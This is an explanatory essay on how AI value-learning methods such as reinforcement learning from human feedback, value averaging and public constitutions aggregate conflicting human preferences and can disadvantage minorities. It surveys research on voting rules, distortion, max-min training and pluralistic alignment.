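A town that cannot agree on a voting rule might take its hard questions to an AI system that has learned from the residents' judgments. Value learning means training an AI system to infer what to aim at from human judgments, choices or stated principles. If the judgments conflict, the training has to combine them, although nobody has to propose a rule or count ballots. An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, point out that a loss function, the formula that measures a model's errors during training, can act as an aggregation rule even when its designers did not mean to choose one.

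### From comparisons to scores

The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback. It starts with a language model that has already learned to write from a large amount of text, and usually has three steps:

1. The model writes several answers to a question, and people look at two at a time and say which they prefer.
2. Developers pool the comparisons and fit a reward model, a second model that gives each possible answer a score. They adjust it until the scores predict people's choices as well as possible.
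3. Developers train the language model to write answers with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from how it wrote before.

In the second step, developers usually assume that the probability of someone preferring answer *x* to answer *y* depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(*x* preferred to *y*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(*x*) − r(*y*))))

Here r(*x*) is the score of *x*. The probability is 50 percent if the two answers have the same score and 73 percent if *x* scores one point more.

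Suppose 100 residents compare two answers to the official's question about the vacant post. Sixty prefer "Hire your brother" and forty prefer "Hire the stranger". The best-fitting scores are 0.41 apart, because that gap corresponds to a 60 percent chance of preferring the first answer. But the gap would be the same if every resident were unsure and had a 60 percent chance of choosing the brother on any given day. The formula gives each answer a single score and doesn't record who preferred it, so the scores can't distinguish disagreement between residents from uncertainty within each of them.

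Halpern and colleagues explain that this approach treats conflicting preferences as noisy observations of a single truth. That is sensible when people judge which of two summaries is more accurate, since most would probably agree after checking, but much less so when they differ in how much weight they give family and the group. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, describe the result as a reward model for a "mythical user", whose preferences best explain everyone's choices but who may not resemble anyone.

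The third step can increase the majority's advantage. In an idealised version, training multiplies each answer's original probability by e^(*k*r), then rescales the probabilities to add up to one. Here r is the answer's score and *k* measures how hard the developers push towards high scores. If the model was equally likely to give either answer at first, it will recommend the brother 60 percent of the time when *k* is 1 and 98 percent of the time when *k* is 10. Halpern and colleagues call this kind of narrowing preference collapse.

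### How a minority's favourite can win

So far, pooling looks like majority rule, but adding a third answer can change the result. Suppose the residents compare these:

- A: "Hire your brother."
- B: "Hire the stranger", with a kind explanation.
- C: "Hire the stranger", with no explanation.

Sixty residents rank three options in the order A, B, C, and forty rank them B, C, A. If each resident compares every pair, A wins 60 percent of its comparisons with each of the other two, so its average is 60 percent. B wins only 40 percent of its comparisons with A but all of those with C, so its average is 70 percent. C's average is 20 percent.

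If we set C's score at 0, the best-fitting scores are about 1.24 for A and 1.55 for B. The reward model predicts that 58 percent of residents prefer B to A, although only 40 percent do. Without C, A would have the higher score.

B also wins under the Borda count, with 240 points to A's 220 and C's 140. In 2023, Anand Siththaranjan and colleagues showed that a reward model fitted to pooled comparisons can rank options by Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the mathematics to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on scoring tournaments.

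If an answer wins more comparisons on average than its score predicts, raising the score improves the fit, and if it wins fewer, lowering the score improves it. At the best fit, every answer's predicted average therefore equals its actual average. Since a higher score always means a higher predicted average, the scores rank the answers by their average wins, which is the Borda order.

Pooling therefore favours answers that do well against many others, even if most people prefer something else. This can help a compromise that nobody hates, but it can also favour bland answers over ones that some people love and others dislike. In the example, B benefits mainly because everyone compared it with a worse version of itself, and it is not much of a compromise.

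This matters in practice because language models often produce many versions of the same answer. Halpern and colleagues describe proposals to give less weight to answers with many near-copies, but somebody has to decide which answers count as similar.

Developers can also change the winner by taking a majority vote on each pair before fitting the scores. A then beats both B and C, so it gets the highest score. The same 100 people's judgments could therefore produce a system that recommends the brother or one that recommends the stranger, depending on whether developers take this vote, which many engineers would regard as data cleaning.

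The reward model matches the Borda count exactly only if there are enough comparisons to know how often each answer would win and the model is free to give every answer any score. Real reward models use the same parameters for all answers, so they can't always do this. For example, if people usually prefer short answers, a crude model that detects only length will score a short answer above a long one even when everyone prefers the long one. Every standard voting rule would follow a unanimous preference, but Halpern and colleagues report a proof that simple reward models can reverse one under a wide range of loss functions.

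### What comparisons leave out

Like votes, comparisons do not record how strongly people feel. To find out how much this can matter, Gölz and colleagues assume that each answer would give each user a satisfaction between 0 and 1. Users tend to choose the answer that satisfies them more, but make more mistakes when the difference is small. β measures how reliably they choose. If β is 5, a user whose satisfaction would be 1 with one answer and 0 with the other picks the better one 99 percent of the time. If the difference is only 0.2, they pick it 73 percent of the time.

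Suppose 32 of a town's 100 residents would get 1 unit of satisfaction from answer X and none from Y, while the other 68 would get 0.2 units from Y and none from X. About 32 people from the first group and 18 from the second will choose X, so the town appears evenly divided. But X would give the residents 32 units in total, and Y only 13.6. The choices would also be split evenly in another town where X and Y were swapped. One anonymous comparison from each person would therefore not be enough to tell the towns apart.

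Gölz and colleagues define a training method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest average satisfaction any system could provide to the average the method provides. A distortion of 1 would be perfect. They prove that every method has a distortion of at least about β/2 if each user makes one comparison. When β is 5, this is roughly 2.5, so for some populations even the best method provides only about 40 percent of the highest possible average satisfaction.

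Reinforcement learning from human feedback can do worse. For large β, its distortion is at least about β, even if developers don't limit how far the system can move from the original model. If they require it to stay close to that model, the distortion can grow exponentially with β. If the choice of one answer in a pair affects which answer people compare it with, the distortion can be unbounded for a given β. With a different method, Nash learning from human feedback, the distortion stays at about β/2 in all these settings. This method looks for a mixture of answers that people would prefer at least half the time over any rival mixture, without scoring the answers.

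These are worst cases, and real users may be much more alike than the populations in these cases. The calculation also assumes that we can compare one person's satisfaction with another's, which Arrow denied. Still, it is worrying that the usual method can fail by the standard of average satisfaction. That standard is undemanding, since a system could achieve a high average while making a few people miserable.

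### Averaging people's values

Developers could instead model each person's values separately and then combine the models. *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making* (2017) proposed this for the Moral Machine, the website where visitors decided whom a driverless car should kill. The data were about 18 million choices made by 1.3 million people. Each person's model is a list of weights, such as how much a victim's age matters, and the combined model averages everyone's weights.

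Averaging counts everybody's weights equally, but it can still disadvantage a minority. *Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) shows mathematically that, in a population of two groups with identical values within each group, the minority's share of disputes won is always smaller than its share of the population.

As a simplified example, suppose 70 percent of people care only about how many people die, and the other 30 percent care only about whether the victims were obeying the law. We can draw the majority's values as an arrow pointing east on a map and the minority's as an arrow pointing north. The average is an arrow with 0.7 units of east and 0.3 units of north, which points 23 degrees north of east.

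Feffer and colleagues assume that the possible accidents vary evenly in every direction. The share of cases on which two arrows give different judgments is then the angle between them divided by 180 degrees. The majority's and minority's arrows are 90 degrees apart, so the two groups disagree on half of all cases. The averaged arrow is 23 degrees from the majority's arrow towards the minority's, so it gives the minority's judgment in about 26 percent of those disputes. This table repeats the calculation for other angles.

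| Angle between the groups' values | Cases on which they agree | Disputes won by a 30% minority |
|---|---|---|
| 30° | 83% | 30% |
| 90° | 50% | 26% |
| 150° | 17% | 12.5% |
| 180° | 0% | 0% |

(The first figure in the last column is slightly below 30 percent before rounding.) The minority loses most where it differs most from the majority, which is probably where it most needs protection. Still, if the town voted separately on every case, a persistent minority of 30 percent would win no disputes. Averaging is better for the minority unless the groups' values are exactly opposed.

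People may also misreport their values. In the 90-degree case, the majority could pretend to slightly prefer sparing people who were breaking the law. If it reported an arrow about 25 degrees south of east, the averaged arrow would point east, exactly canceling the minority's influence. The minority could respond by exaggerating too. Feffer and colleagues found that sometimes neither group can settle on a report, because each keeps wanting to change its own in response to the other's, but that whenever both can settle, the majority wins every dispute.

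A million strangers on a website would struggle to coordinate a lie like this, but a political party or a company could do it more easily. Members of real groups also disagree with one another, which makes the calculation less exact. Feffer and colleagues argue that accounting for this disagreement would not eliminate the problem.

*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (2023) used the actual answers to compare several voting rules with a single model trained on all the data. The voters were models of whole countries, because each respondent had made only 13 choices, too few for an accurate individual model. The single model performed much like a voting rule that isn't designed to produce proportional results, which suggests that it leaned towards majority opinions.

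### Whose ratings the developers use

These results are mostly mathematical, but *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs* (Ali, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment with real ratings. In it, 1,095 people in the United States and Germany each rated five AI answers for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, giving 27,375 ratings in total. All the questions related to gender, and the answers came from a model without safety filters, so some were likely to be offensive.

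Raters of the same answer disagreed about 85 percent of the time. Some of the disagreement was related to gender and race. Men rated the answers as 18 percent less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them as 44 percent more emotionally aware than White participants did. But people within each group also disagreed a lot, so no group had a single set of values that a model could learn.

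Ali and colleagues then trained seven language models on ratings from different groups, using the same number of ratings from each. Models trained on women's ratings produced less toxic answers than those trained on men's. Models scored higher for emotional awareness when trained on liberals' ratings than on conservatives', and when trained on White participants' ratings than on Black participants'. The differences were only about three to five percentage points but appeared consistently across the seven models.

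Another AI model, GPT-4o-mini, assigned these scores. It agreed with human experts 85 percent of the time, but its scoring could fit one group's idea of emotional awareness better than another's. A low score might therefore mean that a model had learned less from its raters, or that it had learned a kind of emotional awareness that GPT-4o-mini failed to detect.

In another part of the experiment, Ali and colleagues kept the raters the same and changed what they did about disagreement.

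| What the researchers did with conflicting ratings | Reduction in toxicity |
|---|---|
| Kept every rating | 0.242 |
| Averaged them | 0.229 |
| Took the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Kept only the first person's rating | 0.146 |
| Kept only answers on which everyone agreed | 0.039 |

Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement contains useful information. The best support for this is the comparison between averaging and majority voting. Both leave one rating for each answer, but averaging reduced toxicity much more. If two people find an answer harmless and a third finds it extremely toxic, an average reflects the third person's view and a majority vote discards it. The poor result in the last row is less informative, because throwing out every disputed answer would have discarded most of the data, and any method might do badly with so little left.

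The experiment does not show that keeping every rating treats minorities fairly. Averaging did nearly as well, and averaging can leave a minority with less than its share of influence. The researchers also chose the outcome, lower toxicity, which might not benefit a group whose main complaint was that the system refused to discuss its religion.

### Changing the values before anyone counts them

The discussion so far takes people's values as given, but someone who wants a particular result could try to change the inputs to the calculation. Baum (2024), in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics*, identifies three decisions that designers must make in any attempt to follow society's values: whose values count (standing), how to find out what those values are (measurement), and how to combine them (aggregation).

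Designers can abuse all three. They could give standing only to their allies, ask loaded questions, or combine the answers in a way that favors their side, much as politicians gerrymander electoral districts to help their own party. Adding a poor copy of "Hire the stranger" to the list of answers would be a similar manipulation. Designers could also try several defensible methods and choose the one that gives the result they want, which would be very hard for anyone else to detect.

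People outside the project can interfere too. In one of Baum's examples, a country builds a powerful AI system that will follow the values of everyone alive. A second country, which has spent its money on weapons instead, kills everyone in the first, and the system then follows the second country's values. Past killings can also change whose values are counted. Baum argues that without the genocide of Indigenous peoples, a survey of humanity's values today might give more weight to nature and to future generations.

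Less violent methods include propaganda and forced assimilation. If AI systems ever had standing, someone could make a billion copies of one with convenient values.

Baum uses "manipulation" for any action that changes society's combined values in a direction the person taking it prefers, so some manipulation is good. The campaign for women's suffrage changed whose values counted, and teaching ethics changes what students value. Designers need a moral standard to tell good manipulation from bad, and they cannot get it from society's combined values, because the standard helps determine what those values are.

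When Baum wrote, he thought that few existing AI systems followed society's combined values, and that those few were mainly for research. According to Halpern and colleagues, however, ordinary training on human feedback already involves decisions like these. Developers decide whom to hire as raters, which answers to show them and how to fit the scores. These choices affect whose values the system learns, even if the developers don't intend to manipulate anybody.

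### Priorities that depend on the question

It is also unclear whether a trained system has a single ranking of values. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) tested ten language models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. They gave each model a 40-item questionnaire based on Schwartz's ten types of value, then described concrete conflicts, such as a country planning a huge water project that would increase its power but devastate the environment downstream.

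In all ten models, benevolence and tradition were more important in concrete conflicts than on the questionnaire. Conformity and power were less important in nine, and universalism, the concern for all people and for nature, was less important in eight. This shift resembles what happened when Ahluwalia‐McMeddes and her colleagues asked British students first to rate moral concerns and then to choose between them.

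Part of the change could come from how the researchers paired the values. For example, they set benevolence only against power and achievement, never against security. But they set universalism against the same two values, and universalism became less important, so the pairing cannot be the whole explanation.

Instructions changed the priorities even more. Zhang and colleagues asked each model to take the side of someone who supported a value, then of someone who opposed it, and compared the answers with a neutral one. In 93 of 100 combinations of model and value, the answers favoured the value most when the model was supporting it and least when it was opposing it. This is not very surprising, since the models had been told which side to take. But when the researchers demanded an immediate choice in an emergency, without assigning a side, security became more important in all ten models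 and pleasure less important.

Some priorities were harder to change. When the researchers invited criticism of self-direction and universalism, all ten models still gave neutral or favourable answers on average, but they readily criticised power, conformity and tradition.

Another AI model, GPT-4o, scored all the answers, although its scores agreed with those of three human judges about as well as the judges agreed with one another. Zhang and colleagues also studied only what the models wrote, so they cannot tell whether training on conflicting judgments caused the changes. But their results make it risky to infer from a questionnaire how a system will advise the official. The system might put fairness to strangers first when she asks about values in general, then favour her brother once she describes his situation, and change its advice again if she adds that she must decide within the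 hour.

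## Ways to protect minorities when AI learns values

Training an AI system on pooled human feedback can leave a minority with almost no influence on it, and researchers have proposed several ways to prevent this. To compare them, suppose a town's AI system can answer a question in three ways. Each answer gives every resident a level of satisfaction between 0 and 1, and we can compare these levels between people.

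| Answer | Majority (70%) | Minority (30%) | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.7 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 1 | 0.3 | 0 |
| C | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

A system that maximises average satisfaction chooses option A and leaves the minority with nothing. A system that follows the max-min rule, which makes the lowest score as high as possible, chooses option C. The average drops from 0.7 to 0.6, which seems a small loss.

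### Training for the worst-off group

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) applies this rule to training on human feedback. Developers choose the number of rater groups and train one reward model for each. An algorithm assigns each rater to the reward model that best predicts that rater's choices, then refits each model to its own raters, repeating both steps until the groups stop changing. While training the language model, the developers repeatedly check which group's reward model gives the lowest average score and adjust the language model to raise that score.

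In a small test with GPT-2, an early language model, 80 percent of the preference data favoured positive film reviews and 20 percent favoured short ones. Ordinary training produced positive but long reviews, while max-min training produced reviews that were positive and short. The conflict was easy to resolve because a review can be both.

In a larger test, the researchers used GPT-4 to simulate the raters. When two groups of simulated raters were the same size, a single reward model predicted 70 percent of one group's choices. When the other group was ten times as large, it predicted only 42 percent of the smaller group's choices, which is worse than chance. GPT-4 also compared the trained systems with the original model on 50 questions. In one pair of groups, the system trained on the ten-to-one data won 55 percent of comparisons by the majority's standards and 45 percent by the minority's.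 The max-min system won 57.5 percent by the majority's standards and 60 percent by the minority's.

The majority lost nothing in this comparison, so the two groups' preferences probably did not conflict much. Some of the minority's gain may also come from balanced data. The researchers tested their grouping method on groups of equal size, and ordinary training on equal groups already had win rates of 56 and 52 percent. With only 50 questions, differences of a few points could be chance.

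Max-min can also require absurd sacrifices. Suppose that in a town of 10,000, 9,900 people have a satisfaction of 0.9 and the other 100 have 0.1. A change to the system would lower the larger group to 0.2 and raise the smaller group to 0.25. Max-min requires this change because the lowest score would rise from 0.1 to 0.2. But 9,900 people would lose 0.7 each so that 100 could gain 0.15 each, and the average would fall from about 0.89 to 0.20.

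The method also protects only the groups that developers look for. If they look for two groups and the town contains three, the smallest will probably be counted as part of a larger one. Its members could then be miserable while the larger group's average looks fine.

### A floor under everyone

A less drastic rule maximises the average but excludes any option that would leave someone below a fixed floor. With a floor of 0.5, the system still chooses C in the first example. With a floor of 0.1, it does not sacrifice the 99 percent in the second. But a floor of 0.15 would require that sacrifice again, so the result depends heavily on who sets the floor.

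Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, apply floors to the combined effects of all a system's choices. They describe each person's preferences as weights on features of the possible outcomes, and calculate how the system's choices would change those features on average across the questions it is likely to face. A person's welfare is the sum of these changes, each multiplied by the person's weight for that feature. Zero welfare is what the person would get from a system that chose at random.

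This is useful for a persistent minority because the calculation shows whether the same people keep losing across questions. But it can also hide a serious wrong. If a system helped deny a man medical treatment, it could still keep him above his floor by giving him years of excellent gardening advice, provided his weights let that advice make up for the loss.

Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that the best system with floors is also the best system for some weighted average, in which people who would otherwise fall below their floor get extra weight. In the example with three answers, C becomes the best choice once the minority's share of the total weight rises from 30 percent to more than 40 percent.

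Researchers tested several rules on people's recorded choices about kidney allocation, food charity, trolley problems and AI answers. The data on AI answers came from 2,387 people, whose preferences they reduced to weights on 15 features. Some of these people did worse than under random choice, both when the system maximised average welfare and when it followed ordinary pooled training. Setting a floor on each person's welfare kept losses within the chosen limit, but average welfare fell as the floor rose, mainly because a few people's floors were hard to meet. These results are calculations of the rules' effects, so they do not show how well a real language model would keep to a floor.

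Wojtowicz and colleagues also considered a lottery, in which a randomly chosen person's preferences settle each question. Under this rule, nobody can gain by lying about their preferences. But in the three-answer example, the lottery would produce A 70 percent of the time and B 30 percent, for an average of 0.58. It would never produce C, because C is nobody's favourite. It would also often impose the weak preferences of a large majority on a few people who care intensely.

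Floors, however, can let one person hold everyone else back. Suppose Anton's weights are the exact reverse of everybody else's. Any system that makes the others better off than random choice makes him worse off by the same amount. If nobody may do worse than under random choice, the town cannot have a system that does better than random choice for anyone. Wojtowicz and colleagues mention a looser floor, which lets each person lose up to a fixed fraction of the most they could have gained. This limits Anton's power, but somebody has to choose the fraction. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that such choices concentrate power in whoever makes them, and leave open who that should be.

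### Showing the range of views

An AI system that only gives advice does not always have to pick one answer. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (2024) set out three other things it could do with disagreement, which Wu and Bodhwani (2026), in *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, define as follows:

- **Overton pluralism** means presenting the range of views that people support or consider defensible. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that are acceptable in public debate. Asked about the vacant post, the system would explain the case for the brother and the case for the stranger.
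- **Steerable pluralism** means answering faithfully from a viewpoint that someone specifies, such as that of a person who puts family first.
- **Distributional pluralism** means giving each answer as often as people in some population give it. If 70 percent of residents would hire the brother, the system would recommend him 70 percent of the time.

All three can go wrong in ways a simple test would miss. A system could cover every view in town by listing every opinion imaginable, so Wu and Bodhwani recommend also measuring what share of the listed views people hold. A system told to answer as a family-first resident may produce a caricature. A system can also match a town's overall opinions while getting every group wrong. Suppose 80 percent of older residents and 20 percent of younger ones favour the brother, and the two groups are the same size. A system that swaps the two percentages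 will still correctly predict that half the town favours him.

A system can omit a small minority from its predicted distribution of answers with little effect on the usual measures of accuracy. In another of Wu and Bodhwani's examples, 70 percent of a group give one answer, 20 percent a second and 10 percent a third. A system that predicts 70, 30 and 0 percent misplaces only a tenth of the total, but it leaves out everyone who gave the third answer.

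Presenting more views also has drawbacks. *Political Neutrality as Balanced Approval* (2026) discusses a study with 1,208 participants that scored answers by the share of reasonable perspectives they included. Adding a perspective always improves that score, but it makes the answer longer and harder to read, and can make members of another group like it less.

A more serious problem is that some widely held views are cruel. If 10 percent of the town wants to drive out a small sect, a system that matches the spread of opinion will recommend expulsion in one conversation out of ten. A system that presents only defensible views could leave expulsion out, but someone must decide what is defensible, and a hostile majority might exclude the sect's own beliefs. Wu and Bodhwani suggest having people judge which views are relevant or defensible, but add that the result depends on who those people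 are and what happens when they disagree.

### Adapting to each user

If people want different things from an AI system, it could learn what each user prefers and respond accordingly, within limits that developers set for everybody. For example, it would refuse to help any user poison a neighbour.

One way to protect minorities is to train a small number of shared reward models and describe each user by how much weight they give to each. In *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*, Freedman (2026) cites evidence that ten comparisons are enough to estimate a new user's weights. This method takes far fewer resources than training a separate model for everyone, and the AI no longer has to choose between a minority's tastes in recipes or jokes and the majority's.

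People must still decide on the common limits together, and they will disagree about them for the same reasons they disagree about other moral questions. Personal advice can also harm people who are not using the system. An assistant that has learned how much the official loves her brother may advise her to hire him. This would harm the stranger, who had no say in how the assistant was trained.

Adapting an AI to each person helps even less when one decision binds everyone, as with the town's single vacancy. Wu and Bodhwani make the related point that predicting each person's preferences accurately does not show that a system represents disagreement in a whole population.

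For shared decisions, Freedman proposes a system in which a language model suggests several answers, a jury of personal reward models ranks them, and a voting rule picks the winner. Developers can later add models to the jury to represent people with newer values, without retraining the whole system.

Freedman tested the idea with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. She gave them made-up weights on the six concerns of moral foundations theory, then estimated those weights from their choices. The estimated models ordered 86 to 91 percent of answer pairs correctly. Juries of 30 then voted on answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. She drew each kind of jury 200 times and compared four voting rules.

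When all the jurors came from the same century, the four rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven cases out of nine. When the jury mixed all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one question out of three. On the other two questions, gender equality and marriage, the most frequent winner was the 16th century's favourite answer under the two rules that rely on jurors' first choices, and the 20th century's under the two that use more of each ranking.

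Freedman invented the jurors' values, so the experiment cannot show how often this would happen with real people. It does show that even with careful modelling of each person, the hardest choice still depends on the voting rule, and that the rule can matter most when disagreement is greatest.

### Principles written by the public

Developers can also train a system on a written list of principles, often called a constitution. In the best-known version, constitutional AI, a language model criticises and revises its own answers to fit the principles, and judges which of two answers follows them better. Companies usually write the list themselves, but members of the public could write it instead.

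In 2023, the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a research organisation, asked about a thousand American adults what principles an AI model should follow. Participants used Polis, a website where people submit short statements and vote on one another's. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) says the model trained on the public's principles performed at least as well as the company's own version, but objects that the process involves "a kind of rule by the majority". This may be slightly too harsh, because Polis groups people who vote alike and can identify statements that every group tends to support. But a principle that matters only to a minority could still fail, because nobody else has a reason to vote for it.

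How votes are combined affects how well people feel represented. *It Takes Three to Converse* (2026) mentions a randomised trial with a nationally representative sample, in which people felt better represented by a summary based on social choice methods than by Polis's summary.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) proposes treating the choice of a constitution as a multi-winner election, in which the candidates are values and the winners form the constitution. Researchers have already designed rules for such elections that represent groups in proportion to their size.

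Suppose 100 residents are choosing ten principles. Seventy of them approve the same ten group-first principles, and thirty approve the same ten family-first ones. If the ten principles with the most votes win, the majority gets all ten. A proportional rule called the method of equal shares instead gives each resident one token and adopts a principle when its supporters contribute ten tokens between them. The residents would then adopt seven group-first principles and three family-first ones.

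Nobody has to say in advance who belongs to the minority, because the votes reveal it. But the rule protects only people who vote alike. If the thirty split into six groups of five, each wanting different principles, no group would be large enough to secure even one. The town could instead reserve places for particular groups, but it would then have to decide which groups count and who belongs to them. Even with equal shares, somebody has to decide who may vote and which principles are on the ballot.

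A proportional constitution may also contain conflicting principles. If seven principles favour the group and three favour family, the system still cannot determine from them alone whom the official should hire. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (2026) treats principles as voters that judge pairs of answers, so developers need one rule for choosing the principles and another for combining their judgments.

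Another way to protect minorities is to let them block what they most dislike. *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives* (2026) applies one such rule, the proportional veto, to the search for statements that a whole group can accept. Roughly, a coalition of 30 percent of the group can block a statement if all its members prefer the same set of more than 70 percent of the alternatives to it. The thirty residents could use such a veto to keep out a principle that treated them as enemies, but not to get a principle they needed. A cruel minority would also have the same veto as a vulnerable one.

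Bachmann and colleagues would extend collective control to other decisions, including whether to build a system, what data to use, and how well it must perform before anyone may use it. They would also check whether a finished system keeps disappointing the same people. In one of their examples, a chatbot that helps school students choose a degree repeatedly leaves out a university that offers suitable courses. They warn that equal treatment is not enough, because a system could achieve it by ignoring everybody. Their paper is a proposal without experiments, and it does not settle who should have a say or whether people more affected by a system should have more votes.

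### Whether preferences are the right input

Most of these proposals start from people's preferences and look for a fairer way to combine them. Some philosophers think this is the wrong starting point. Neuman (2026), in *Justice After Identity*, argues that preferences are relevant evidence but not the final standard, since they may rest on misinformation or be adapted to oppressive conditions. Popularity does not make a discriminatory policy just. If most of the town believes a false rumour about the sect, even a perfect summary of the residents' preferences will reflect the rumour.

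The philosopher Iason Gabriel argued in 2020 that the main task is to find fair principles for AI that people can endorse on reflection despite their moral disagreements, rather than to discover which morality is true. On this view, designers could look for principles acceptable from many moral starting points, or ask what principles people would choose if they didn't know their own position in society. Harsanyi and Rawls both used this second test but arrived at different principles.

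In 2025, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov argued that crowdsourcing, human feedback and written constitutions all fail to accommodate reasonable moral disagreement. They think none of these methods gives people good reason to believe that a system's answers to controversial questions are correct, or good political reason to accept the answers anyway. Suppose the official hires her brother on an AI system's advice. The stranger could ask why he should trust the moral judgment of whoever rated the system's answers or wrote its principles. If they have no special moral insight, he could ask what gave them authority over him. He may have had no part in training the system, whereas a resident who loses a fair election had a vote and can try again next time.

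Defenders of social choice reply that some rule is always in use, because AI training "already implements a voting rule", as An and Du put it. Wojtowicz and colleagues add that ordinary training already distributes harm among people. If developers refuse to choose a rule, they will get whichever one their software applies, and the people hurt by that rule will find it harder to object.

This is a good reason to choose the rule openly, but it does not answer Schuster and Kilov, because a town that has to use some voting rule may still have no rule that gives the losers a good reason to accept the result. It also does not show that a system should count every preference, including the wish to drive out the sect.

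Gabriel's approach does not avoid aggregation either. If the town's residents disagree about which principles are fair, they will need a way to choose, and a vote on principles can have the same winners and losers as a vote on cases. The approach helps most when people who disagree about a case can agree on a more general principle.

*Beyond Preferences* (2026) draws principles from the reasons and values people give, as well as from their choices. When participants compared whole constitutions, they preferred this method's to a rival method's on every measure, but they had little preference when they judged the principles one at a time. A constitution's popularity may therefore depend on how its principles fit together, which a method that elects them separately could miss. The researchers also say that developers should check a constitution with the people it affects before using it, because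 an algorithm selects the final principles and those people may never have seen them.
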